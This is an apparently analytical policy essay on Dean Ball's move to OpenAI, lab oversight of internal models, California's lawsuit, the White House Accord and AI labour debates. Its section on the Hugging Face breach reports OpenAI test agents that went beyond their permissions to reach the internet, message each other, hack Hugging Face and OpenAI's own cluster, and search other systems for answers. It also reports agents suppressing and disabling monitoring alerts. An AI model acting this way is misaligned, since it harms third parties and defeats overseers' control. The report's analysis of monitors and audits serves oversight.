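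OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model, and for a Critical model it needs them during development too. It promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had worked out what those safeguards should be. The framework also applies to important agents that OpenAI deploys only internally, if they are a substantial advance in capability. But for most models, the main checkpoint is the decision to deploy.

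Three sets of people take part in that decision:

- The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, reviews the evidence and the safeguards and makes a recommendation.
- The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he appoints, makes the final decision and can accept any risk that remains.
- The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can demand information. The board can reverse a decision.

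The board committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised. Under OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the committee can order safeguards, including halting a model's release. That power also gives it a lot of influence over internal use, because executives need its goodwill later. But the commitment is about release, and a model that stays inside the company might never come before the committee for a release decision.

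The framework has no role for Strategic Futures or for the MAC, the internal body on which Ball expected to sit. To change how OpenAI uses a model internally, Ball would have to persuade the people who do have a role.

Training runs and tests are also much harder for senior people to supervise than releases. OpenAI might release a few major models in a year, and executives can discuss each one at length, but its researchers start runs all the time. In practice, much of the control therefore lies with the people who set up a run, watch it or have the authority to stop it at night, an arrangement that went badly wrong in July.

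### The breach of Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began training several research models that it did not plan to release. It then tested one of them on 898 difficult hacking exercises, without all the safeguards it gives to customers' models, because safeguards would have made it harder to find out what the model could do.

The agents had no permission to use the internet or, in many runs, to communicate with one another. They found ways to do both, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The 198 exercises that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 93% of those the agents discussed. Some agents that were stuck looked for answers in other companies' systems. From 10 July they used previously unknown security flaws and credentials found online to break into Hugging Face, where they reached many servers and took a limited amount of private data.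 They also got into OpenAI's network, and by 19 July they had full control of one research cluster. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

Much of this cheating was pointless because most of the agents already had the right answers. They wrongly believed that the scoring system would require more proof.

A few agents refused to take part, but the human controls worked less well. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how serious this was. They fixed the faults they knew about, and the tests started again. OpenAI had also built monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running them on these tests.

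OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be a little generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors already knowing what had happened. It also found that the model could become over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. Both findings suggest that OpenAI had tools that could have prevented much of the damage, but either decided not to use them in internal tests or failed to notice that they were missing.

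The Hugging Face breach is strong evidence for Ball's view that internal deployment matters. OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage, so no rule that starts at release would have applied to it. The day before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, it described a similar case, in which it paused another unreleased model that had escaped from a test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

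OpenAI paused some of its training and, in late August, was still holding back its largest planned run. It now requires monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. It also wrote clearer rules on who must respond to a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. If the people on duty can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This moves an important decision from senior executives to engineers, which makes sense because agents can do a lot in one night.

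### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI's business and the nonprofit foundation that controls it on 16 November. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers dangerous (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

California Attorney General Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed their protections and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also accuses it of breaking its internal policies while assuring the public that it was being careful. Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing,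 but refused to give details of all the incidents. According to Boone, Bonta also pointed out that OpenAI had reported in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major lab had found. He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. OpenAI did publish a lot about the breach, including when its own staff had missed warnings, but that doesn't answer Bonta's complaint about the other incidents.

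OpenAI and Bonta also seem to disagree on how OpenAI found out. OpenAI said in August that one of its own alerts, on 19 July, led it to connect the activity with Hugging Face the next day. Bonta wrote that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. Even by its August account, OpenAI took nine or ten days to realise that its agents had broken into another company.

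On the front page of the complaint, Bonta cites California's laws on unfair competition and on public nuisances, meaning activities that endanger the community. Both laws are much older than AI, and neither depends on whether a company has released anything. He does not cite SB 53 there, but it could still matter because the unfair competition law lets the state rely on breaches of other laws. General laws like these can apply to a lab's internal tests, but usually only after something has gone wrong, and a judge with no particular knowledge of AI would have to decide which precautions were good enough.

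### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, promising more control over their internal work. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Their commitments are voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

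The Accord had no dates at first. The administration's AI task force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, agreed some with the companies in early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, set them out. By 31 December 2026, each company will:

- form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models;
- hire an external auditor;
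- announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls.

By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review the company's compliance.

OpenAI's existing Preparedness team and board safety committee could meet some of these commitments. Hiring an auditor would be a bigger change, but the companies have not agreed on a deadline for auditors to finish. A lab could sign a contract on 31 December and still be discussing in the spring what the auditor may see.

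The pledges are voluntary, but ignoring them could be unwise. In October the task force told labs to report incidents in which their models go rogue, and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Labs also remember what happened to Anthropic in June. This gives the administration a lot of informal power over how labs use their models internally, but companies cannot easily tell in advance what it would count as a failure.

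### What could an auditor check that a company team cannot?

An outside auditor would probably add very little technically, because OpenAI's staff know its systems better than any visitor and can look at everything an auditor could. But an auditor doesn't work for the people whose decisions they are checking, which matters most for fairly simple questions that nobody inside has much reason to ask.

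An outside auditor can check whether the monitors are running at all. Suppose a lab is billed for 1,000 training runs and tests in a month, but its monitoring records list only 930. The auditor can ask for an explanation of the other 70 without being a top AI researcher. A company team could make the same comparison, but it might have to tell a senior colleague that an important experiment should stop, and that colleague may have approved the missing 70. At OpenAI, a check like this in June could have found that the monitors were not covering the hacking tests.

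An auditor could also take ten alerts from the past six months and find out who saw each one, how long it took to reach someone who could stop the run, and why the run continued. OpenAI's staff noticed the first signs in late May, so the failure was largely in communication. Junior employees may be more willing to describe that sort of failure to an outsider, especially if the auditor can keep their names confidential.

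Bonta says that OpenAI did not follow its own policies, and OpenAI says that it takes misalignment seriously. Outsiders have no good way to judge either claim. An auditor with access to the full list of incidents could count the losses of control under a fixed definition and use the same definition at Anthropic and Google. Without such an audit, a lab that looks hard for problems and reports 80 of them may seem worse than one that hardly looks.

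METR and another research group, Redwood Research, have already done some of this work. They investigated the models' behaviour in the July breach and published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's. But they had access because OpenAI agreed to it. An auditor who depends on the lab for access can look only where the lab allows, and one who depends on it for fees may not press very hard. Ball proposes to address this by having the government license auditors, but the Accord's published deadlines do not include licensing.

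Auditors would be a poor defence against a sudden emergency. Bonta says the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, so an auditor who visits once a year would almost certainly miss it. Auditors could test the alarms beforehand, for instance by having a harmless agent break a rule and timing how long staff take to stop it. If staff took six hours, the auditor could report this to the board committee, but none of the commitments with a date requires the lab to fix the problem or tell the public.

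## Can Ball disagree with OpenAI in public?

Ball can criticise OpenAI in his newsletter, on X and in his book without asking permission first. But the exceptions he announced cover lawsuits and confidential plans, so he is least free to discuss how a lab governs itself, the subject he joined to study. By early December 2026, no outlet had reported a clear public disagreement between him and the company.

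### The terms he announced

When Ball announced the move in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he said that nobody at OpenAI approves or edits the newsletter, his X account or his book, which Penguin Press plans to publish in 2027. He said this meant he could publicly disagree with OpenAI and its leaders. OpenAI seems to have respected this from the start. Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, said the company had not asked to review his June interview with Ball and had not seen it before publication.

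Ball described some exceptions that he hoped readers would find reasonable. If OpenAI is in a prominent lawsuit, the law may limit what he can say about it, particularly if his job has given him private information about the case. He also can't discuss future products or other confidential plans.

Almost any company would insist on these limits, but they restrict Ball a lot. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach is about how OpenAI ran its internal tests. Ball may have to say nothing about it, even though a think tank scholar could write that the company had been careless. The legal reason for his silence gets stronger as he learns more about the breach at work. Most of what he learns about training runs, or about the internal body he expected to join, will also be confidential. He can speak much more freely about Congress and the White House, which he already knew well.

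Ball also warned readers that his tone would change with the role. He wrote that he had been unusually frank for a White House staffer, but communicated quite differently after returning to a think tank. He said he would have to find the right tone at OpenAI over time, but insisted that he, not OpenAI, would choose it.

This makes his independence harder to judge. In June he called the export controls on Anthropic "simply cartoonish". Readers would notice if he wrote that about an OpenAI decision, but if he wrote that he saw the decision a little differently, they could not tell whether he disagreed mildly or was softening a strong disagreement.

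### Editing and incentives

Even if OpenAI does not edit Ball's writing, the incentives of working there can affect which subjects he chooses, and he may not notice this as he would an editor's cuts. Nothing in the terms he announced stops OpenAI from dismissing him over something he has published.

Money is the most obvious incentive. OpenAI's advertisement for his program manager offered equity as well as a salary, so Ball probably has equity too. Suppose he would lose $2 million in shares by leaving early, and he thinks he has a 5% chance of losing his job over a harsh essay. The essay would cost him $100,000 on average, not counting lost salary. He might still write it, but he would need a good reason. OpenAI's planned stock market listing adds to the pressure, because bad publicity could lower the value of those shares. Lawyers also usually restrict what staff say about a company around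 the time it goes public.

Access may matter more to Ball than money. He joined to learn how a lab works from the inside, so he needs researchers and executives to talk to him. If they expect to read a hostile account of a meeting in his newsletter, they will stop inviting him, and he could keep his job but learn very little from it. Loyalty also discourages public criticism, since most people find it harder to attack colleagues they like.

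If Ball agrees with OpenAI, though, that does not prove he was pressured. The argument against delaying releases that Willison quoted from Ball's June essay suited his future employer, but Ball had opposed government approval of individual models long before OpenAI offered him a job.

Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that he would have resigned if he had still been in the Trump administration when the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, because that was one of his "red flags". He had left six months earlier, so he never had to make that choice. According to the notes published with the interview, he wrote a letter to himself before entering government and was tempted to write another one. This is a sensible precaution, since people's standards can drift in a new job, but nobody else can hold him to a private letter.

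### OpenAI's record on staff speech

OpenAI used to put much stronger pressure on people who left. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose the equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, refused. He said the equity he was risking made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

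Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published documents that made it harder to believe he had not known. Altman had signed company papers giving OpenAI broad powers to take back equity. Jason Kwon, who is now Ball's manager, had signed a letter telling a departing employee to accept the exit agreement within 60 days or lose their stake. Kwon apologised and took responsibility for how long the problem had lasted.

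OpenAI dropped the terms within days. It told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released them from the promise not to criticise the company unless the promise was mutual. It also removed the clause from its standard exit papers. Later it set up an anonymous hotline and published its policy on raising concerns, which protects staff who report wrongdoing to regulators.

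These changes mostly help people who have left or who are reporting misconduct. They give current employees no general right to criticize company policy in public, so Ball depends on the arrangement he made for himself. If he ever resigned in protest, the changes would presumably let him explain why without losing shares he had already earned, though he still couldn't reveal confidential information.

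OpenAI has also had trouble with researchers who wanted to publish more. Miles Brundage, the former head of AGI Readiness, cited limits on publishing as one reason he left in 2024. Tom Cunningham, an economist who studied the effects of AI, left in September 2025. In December, WIRED reported that Cunningham had told colleagues their team was caught between doing rigorous research and acting as the company's advocacy arm. Some of WIRED's sources said OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish findings about economic harm. Kwon responded in an internal memo that the company should talk about hard subjects but also build solutions, because it was putting the technology into the world.

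What Cunningham complained about could also happen at Strategic Futures, which covers the labour market, publishes on OpenAI's website and reports to Kwon. If the team found that AI was about to put a million accountants out of work, OpenAI could follow Kwon's reasoning and hold back the finding until it had a solution to announce. Ball could still discuss the subject in his newsletter, but probably not the unpublished data.

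The most encouraging precedent is Joshua Achiam, who ran the Mission Alignment team in October 2025. OpenAI had subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, and Kwon defended the subpoenas on X. Achiam posted that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his whole career by saying so. He stayed at OpenAI for another nine months. The company closed his team about four months after the post, but no public evidence links the two events.

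So a fairly senior person at OpenAI could criticise the company by name and keep his job. But the subpoenas were part of OpenAI's legal fight with Elon Musk, and Ball's exception for litigation might keep him from making a similar comment.

### What he has published since July

Ball promised two or three newsletter posts a month, and perhaps more if he had time. He said he had kept this rate for several months. He had published slightly more in the winter, with three posts in December 2025, four in January (one of them a repost) and three in February. At the promised rate, he would have written between 10 and 15 posts from his first day at OpenAI to early December. It is unclear whether he did. The number of posts would be weak evidence of his freedom to criticise OpenAI, since they could all be about other subjects, such as Congress.

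His behaviour on X is better evidence. In July he posted about Chinese and open-weight models, and a Pentagon official was insulting him before he had been at OpenAI for two weeks. A company that checked his posts in advance would probably have tried to avoid this, so OpenAI very likely doesn't interfere with his account. But the people he annoyed were government officials, and he had been annoying them for months before he joined.

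Ball's pieces for OpenAI's blog, an introduction in August and *The Silent Consensus* in November, are less independent than his newsletter. The terms he announced do not mention the blog, so he has not promised readers that OpenAI did not change either piece.

Ball came closest to publicly disagreeing with OpenAI in June, when he had accepted the job but not yet started. He attacked the secret testing in an executive order that Altman had praised. The difference was small, though, because OpenAI also wanted to move testing to a civilian body.

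Ball has had other chances to disagree with OpenAI in public. He prefers private auditors to the compulsory government tests that OpenAI wants, and the limits on superintelligence that Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November seem to go further than he would like. No outlet had reported an objection from him by early December, though the proposal was then less than a week old.

This may have an innocent explanation. Ball may agree with more of these positions than his earlier writing suggests, or he may be saving his criticism for the book. He may also have argued against them inside the company, as Kwon said he wanted Ball to do. Ball has little reason to attack a policy publicly if he can change it internally. But outsiders can't tell whether he is influencing policy or just staying quiet, so they have learned very little so far about whether he would criticise his employer publicly.

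A useful comparison is OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who published *An Alien Mind* on the company's website on 5 September. In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) called it the most candid statement from a frontier lab this year about what its builders think they are making. OpenAI evidently lets senior staff publish alarming views about the technology. But OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory safety rules that same month, so Pachocki's call for such rules matched company policy. OpenAI staff can probably speak more frankly about the dangers of AI than about the company's mistakes.

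### *The Silent Consensus*

Ball's most ambitious work since July began as a lecture to Harvard's government department on 22 October. OpenAI published the adapted text on 18 November, with a note that the views were his own and not necessarily those of OpenAI or its other employees.

Ball opened with "Black October", a name some people had given to a series of critical security flaws that AI systems had just found in the core infrastructure of the internet. He expected such emergencies to overlap and get worse, and much of AI policy to be made during them. He then set them aside to ask where AI might be taking society in the longer term.

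His argument starts from the belief, which he thinks most AI researchers share, that AI will eventually exceed human intelligence. If so, AI will also be better than people at running companies and governments, and people will gradually hand them over to it. A company might let AI choose its suppliers, then set its prices, then decide which managers to promote. Each step would make the company more profitable, and eventually people would no longer be running it, even though nobody had seized power.

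Ball calls this belief a "silent consensus" because people in the industry assume the outcome is inevitable, even though they don't think it is good. According to The Harvard Crimson, he told the audience, "I despise the silent consensus." He wants people to use AI to extend their own abilities and to become "not a transhuman, but a man expanded".

People discuss this consensus publicly. Sun (2026), who covers the AI industry, wrote in May that most people she knew in it thought "the median person is screwed" and did not know what to do about it. Tech Policy Press' *Why College Graduates and Pope Leo See Through the AI Sales Pitch* called the same outlook the "San Francisco consensus" and mocked it as impervious to reality. The day after OpenAI published Ball's essay, Polemic Paine (2026), in *AI and the Fear of Mass Unemployment*, discussed a widely shared clip in which Tao Lin, who works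 on safeguards at Anthropic, said that human employment would go away and nearly everyone would have to live on welfare.

Ball's title is still partly fair. Sun and Lin mainly discussed jobs, while Ball also worries about who runs companies and governments. Few people in the industry openly campaign for a future in which humans don't run either.

The essay is also in tension with OpenAI's goals. The company's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI is trying to build, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A critic with no ties to OpenAI would probably have asked whether the company was helping bring about the future Ball despises. The Harvard Crimson's account of the lecture includes no criticism of OpenAI by name.

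### The evidence from employment

Ball's main evidence against the consensus is that most people still have jobs. He argued that a believer told five or ten years ago about today's AI would have predicted much higher joblessness than there is now. If believers overestimated how quickly AI would displace workers, they may also be overestimating how many it will eventually displace.

An example from Anthropic in the summer of 2026 is good evidence that staff at an AI company can publicly disagree with its leadership. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, reported that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

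A survey of 1,250 American workers found something similar, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). The polling firm YouGov ran it in July and August for the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon. About 3% of the workers said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while about 9% credited AI with a promotion or other advancement and 6% had found a kind of job that did not exist before AI.

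But 3% of the roughly 160 million workers in the United States would mean nearly five million lost jobs. The estimate is rough, because fewer than 40 people in the survey gave that answer and workers don't always know why they lost a job.

The November figures are worse for Ball. Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026) covered a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if its pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributed the gap to less hiring rather than layoffs, and named AI as a possible cause.

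A survey that asks workers whether they have lost a job can easily miss this, because a graduate who applies for 200 office jobs and ends up working in a restaurant has not lost one. Total employment hides it too, because the country gained about 3.7 million jobs over the period even as white-collar work shrank. So Ball's evidence is weakest for white-collar work, which is the kind AI does best.

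But the November report does not prove that AI caused the decline. In April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old and could do little office work on its own, so the decline probably began for other reasons, such as higher interest rates and over-hiring during the pandemic. The 1.5 million figure also depends on the assumption that white-collar jobs would have kept growing at their old rate. I think Ball is right that AI has displaced people more slowly than its abilities suggested, though this is less clear than it was in the summer.

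The delay may not last. If a job has ten tasks and AI can do nine of them, the employer still needs someone for the tenth, and that person may get much more done and earn more. Once AI can do the tenth, the employer may need nobody. Employment in that job could look healthy for years and then fall quickly, so today's figures are compatible with both Ball's hopes and the consensus he rejects.

Polemic Paine gives a more hopeful reason to expect people to keep working. In 1790 about nine in ten working Americans farmed, compared with under 2% today, and no farmer then could have imagined the jobs that replaced farming. This is a fair point against anyone who is sure work will end. But people got those new jobs because machines couldn't do them, and AI might be able to do many of the next ones as soon as they appear.

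### Gradual disempowerment and autonomous companies

Ball writes about more than jobs, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents a more careful version of the view he attacks. The paper argues that people could lose control of society without any AI system rebelling. Its reasoning is close to Ball's August argument about governments that no longer need their citizens, but it also covers economies and cultures.

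The losses can also make one another worse. Companies that replace staff with AI might earn more and spend some of the profit lobbying for rules that favour automation. Those rules would shrink people's economic role further, leaving them with less money and influence to oppose the next set of rules.

Ball takes this mechanism seriously. Kulveit and colleagues, like Ball, refuse to accept the outcome, and they published their paper to encourage people to prevent it. Accepting their theory therefore does not require the fatalism that Ball dislikes.

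It does make employment a poor measure of human control. A loan officer who used to decide each application might now follow an AI system's recommendation 99 times out of 100. The officer would still count as employed, but the AI would be making nearly all the decisions. To detect this, researchers would need to know how often staff overrule AI systems and whether they would notice a bad recommendation. Ball also said that disempowerment in general was less advanced than believers would have expected. That may be true, but it is much harder to check than a claim about unemployment.

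Competition is a problem for his appeal to choice. Suppose two shipping companies offer the same service, and one keeps people in charge of pricing and routes even though this makes it 5% more expensive. Its managers may want humans to stay in control, but most customers will choose the cheaper company. People can decide for themselves how to use AI, but a company whose choice puts it at a disadvantage may not survive.

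Ball concedes much of this. He told the Harvard audience that if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window". This is a big concession because people who hold the consensus expect AI companies to beat human competitors.

It also creates a difficulty for Ball's own politics, because he wants only narrow collective action and keeping people in charge of companies could require much more. If AI-run companies won customers fairly, a government could keep people in charge only by restricting free competition, for example by requiring every company to have human directors with real authority. Officials would have to check that the directors were not just approving whatever the AI proposed. Companies could move to countries without the rule, so governments would need to agree on it and enforce it across borders.

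## Why did Trump officials attack the hire, and what did it cost OpenAI?

Ball had been criticising the Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic since February 2026, so he already had enemies in Washington when he joined OpenAI. In July he posted about a Chinese AI model, and David Sacks, the White House adviser, thought the post sounded like a plan to protect OpenAI from competition. A month later, officials warned through the press that hiring Ball had put the company's relationship with the government at risk. By early December OpenAI was still working with the administration and Ball still had his job, but the hire may have harmed the company in ways outsiders can't see.

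### "Clawed"

The quarrel began with the Pentagon's move to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk. Axios' *Former Trump official* (2026) reported on 28 February that Ball had called the move "attempted corporate murder" on X. A few days later he explained his view in Hyperdimensional's *Clawed*, an essay that opens with his father's death in 2014 and then compares it with the slow decline of the American republic. He did not blame the decline on any one president, but he called the week's events a "death rattle".

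Ball's argument was more moderate than his imagery. He agreed that a private company probably should not set policy for the military. He compared two limits a manufacturer might put on a fighter jet. Saying that the jet is not certified above a certain altitude is a technical warning, while forbidding the air force to fly that high is a policy. Anthropic's restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons felt to him more like policy. But the Trump administration had accepted those restrictions when it expanded the contract in July 2025. Ball was in the White House at the time but did not work on the deal.

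Ball thought the Pentagon should have cancelled Anthropic's contract and written purchasing rules to keep such terms out of classified work. Anthropic would then have lost only its defence business. Instead, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to stop all military contractors from having "any commercial relations" with the company. Taken literally, this would have cut Anthropic off from its cloud computing and chip suppliers and forced Amazon, Google and Nvidia to sell their stakes in it. Ball doubted that Hegseth had the power to do this, but still thought every investor would hear the same message: "do business on our terms, or we will end your business".

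Some of Ball's criticism now looks exaggerated. He had also said he could not recommend investing in American AI to anyone, according to Gizmodo's *‘Corporate Murder’*, yet by June Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The designation was narrower than Hegseth had threatened. Ball's objection to the government's methods has held up better, because a federal judge struck down one of the two designations as unconstitutional, although an appeals court upheld the other.

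Ball's criticism probably stung more because he had worked in the White House. Gizmodo put "Trump's Former AI Advisor" in its headline. In *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic*, a New York Times interview, Klein introduced him as a former White House adviser who was "furious" with the administration. This may be why officials later disputed how important he had been there. In June, Ball made matters more personal by saying he would have resigned over the designation, which implied that his former colleagues should have resigned too.

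When Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary, attacked Ball in July, the two had already been on opposite sides of the fight over Anthropic for five months. In late February, Michael accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of having a "God-complex". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which reported that remark, also quoted Ball calling the campaign against Anthropic a "jihad". Ball thought the motive was political, and *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) quotes him as saying that the Pentagon disliked the company's "general political vibe".

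### The posts about Kimi

On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released the model Kimi K3. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind coding tests and was roughly 40% cheaper. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights on 27 July, so that any company could run it on its own machines. Ball responded on X on 17 July, 11 days after he started at OpenAI.

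Ball argued that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist", a phrase quoted in Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). A frontier lab spends billions on computing power and expects to earn it back by selling access to its models. If customers can get a model nearly as good for little more than the cost of running it, the lab earns less and investors have less reason to fund the next one. Ball thought that without private money, the state would probably end up providing AI as a public utility. He called this "full AI communism" and "a dystopian hellscape", according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

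Most of the trouble came from Ball's prediction, reported by Axios, that the Trump administration would eventually settle on creating regulatory risk around Chinese models as "their best strategy". Officials would only have to leave companies unsure whether using Kimi might get them into trouble later, and would not need to ban it. Ball pointed out that several agencies, including the Pentagon, had already blocked their staff from using Chinese AI, and he thought this had sent regulated companies a message.

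A fairly small risk can change a company's decision. Suppose a bank could save $4 million by moving its AI work to Kimi, but its lawyers see a 10% chance that regulators will later make it remove the model, at a cost of $50 million. The expected loss of $5 million exceeds the savings, so the bank stays with its American supplier even though no official has ordered it to.

That supplier might well be OpenAI. Sacks asked whether Ball was confessing to a strategy of regulatory capture, meaning the shaping of rules to serve the regulated companies instead of the public. He added that nobody should use regulatory uncertainty as a weapon against competitors. Ball replied the same weekend that he did not favour "ill-justified soft-law discouragement of Chinese AI". (Soft law is official pressure without a binding rule.)

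### Was Ball proposing regulatory capture?

Ball's words do not show that he was recommending the policy. "Their best strategy" most naturally means the best one for the administration's own purposes. it-daily's *Debate on Open-Weight Models* said that Ball had advocated regulatory uncertainty, but the passage it quoted begins "I suspect that", which usually introduces a forecast.

His earlier writing also supports his account. In "Clawed" he observed that companies with government business avoided the Chinese developer DeepSeek because the regulatory risk was too high. He was complaining that the Pentagon had just created the same kind of risk for American AI. In June he attacked the administration for controlling labs through standards that nobody could read. It would be odd for him to recommend similar methods three weeks later, though working for a new employer could have changed his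 views.

Still, Ball was careless. When a former White House adviser predicts that Chinese models will become risky to use, the bank's lawyers have another reason to worry, and his employer benefits whether or not he intended it. He also made the prediction while describing a world of open models as a dystopia, so readers could easily assume that he wanted the government to hold them back. Sacks was already looking out for this sort of thing and, on the day of Ball's post, had warned in a statement to Axios about "companies seeking regulatory capture".

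Michael was much ruder. He called Ball the "supreme village idiot" of AI and put the gap between his real and imagined IQ at about 40 points. He also argued that agencies had blocked Chinese AI through a "democratic process" and "not some Deep State scheme". He was at least partly right, since Congress had restricted DeepSeek on federal and defence networks in 2025. But this doesn't refute Ball, who was talking about the effect on companies outside government. A bank can still decide to avoid Chinese AI because of such a law, even if Congress passed it openly.

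The administration was divided over Chinese models. Security officials had considered trade blacklists and an executive order on open models, but disagreement among their colleagues had prevented both. Two days after Michael's post, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones and that officials would look into them, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Ball had publicly predicted that one side would win this ongoing dispute, and Sacks was on the other side, which probably explains some of the anger.

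### The complaint about open models

People who accept that Ball was only forecasting can still object to an OpenAI executive calling a world of open models dystopian. Axios pointed out that labs with closed models stand to gain from tougher scrutiny of open ones, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning Washington about open models that month. OpenAI said Ball's comments were not its official position, and a spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness". The company has an open model and said it wanted wider access within a national framework, but it had not explained how that would work.

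This is a drawback of letting Ball write without approval. OpenAI had given up the right to stop the post, but reporters still described him as an OpenAI executive, so the company took much of the blame for an opinion it had not reviewed.

Ball's arguments also drew criticism on their merits. Truth on the Market argued that the government's real complaints, about fraudulent access to American models and smuggled chips, had little to do with publishing weights. Scientific American suggested that Moonshot had a practical reason to give its model away, since publishing the weights would let other organisations host it. Three days after the launch, the company had run out of computing capacity and had to stop accepting new subscribers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a technology adviser in Biden's White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem" for research,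 because researchers can modify open models and study them more freely.

Ball is right that somebody has to pay for training, but "inherently" is too strong. A company can publish a model's weights and still charge for running it, and a chipmaker can give models away to sell more chips. The post was also a change of emphasis for Ball, who in 2025 had worried that the courts would treat developers of open-weight models unfairly. That earlier worry suggests he had no old grudge against them, though a critic could reply that his tone changed soon after he changed jobs.

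### The warning in August

The New York Post's August exclusive described Ball as "in the middle of a heated feud" with the administration. White House officials warned that OpenAI had "risked its relationship with the government" by giving him a senior role, according to the opening that Ground News reproduced. The same officials disparaged his work on the AI Action Plan, and one suggested he might be irrelevant. These complaints are somewhat inconsistent, because hiring someone irrelevant would be unlikely to endanger a company's relationship with the White House.

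Ball made his harshest criticisms between February and June, before he started at OpenAI. Officials had little leverage over a think tank, but OpenAI wants government contracts, meetings and smooth launches for its models, so it was a much better target for a warning. Paul Roetzer of SmarterX suspected that officials were angriest about Ball's statement, in a 26 June essay, that nobody he knew in the administration had frontier AI experience. This is a guess, but the statement insulted many more people than Ball's posts about Kimi did.

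OpenAI answered that Ball's role is research, not lobbying. As evidence, it pointed to an 18 June post in which Jason Kwon, Ball's manager, said he was "really glad Dean is joining OpenAI". Ball joked about the article.

The company's answer is accurate but incomplete. Its Global Affairs department does the lobbying, but Ball's job includes proposals for legislation, and the answer doesn't address his public writing, which is what had annoyed officials. By reusing a welcome message about two months old, OpenAI avoided both disowning him and defending what he had said. This was a sensible way to calm things down, but it reveals little about what the company told the White House in private.

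### OpenAI's relations with the administration since July

When OpenAI hired Ball, Axios considered the company "more deft at navigating Washington" than its competitors. The July quarrel did not immediately change that. A week after Michael's insults, *What OpenAI will show the White House this week* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Sam Altman was about to brief the administration on a model that had solved an 80-year-old mathematics problem and hacked Hugging Face.

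The briefing came before the Post's article, so events in the autumn are a better test of the officials' warning. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On 29 September it and five other companies signed the White House Accord, and in early December it agreed deadlines with the administration's AI task force. This is very different from the treatment Anthropic received in February and June. But signing the Accord is weak evidence of good relations, because Anthropic signed it too, four days after an appeals court upheld the company's designation as a supply chain risk.

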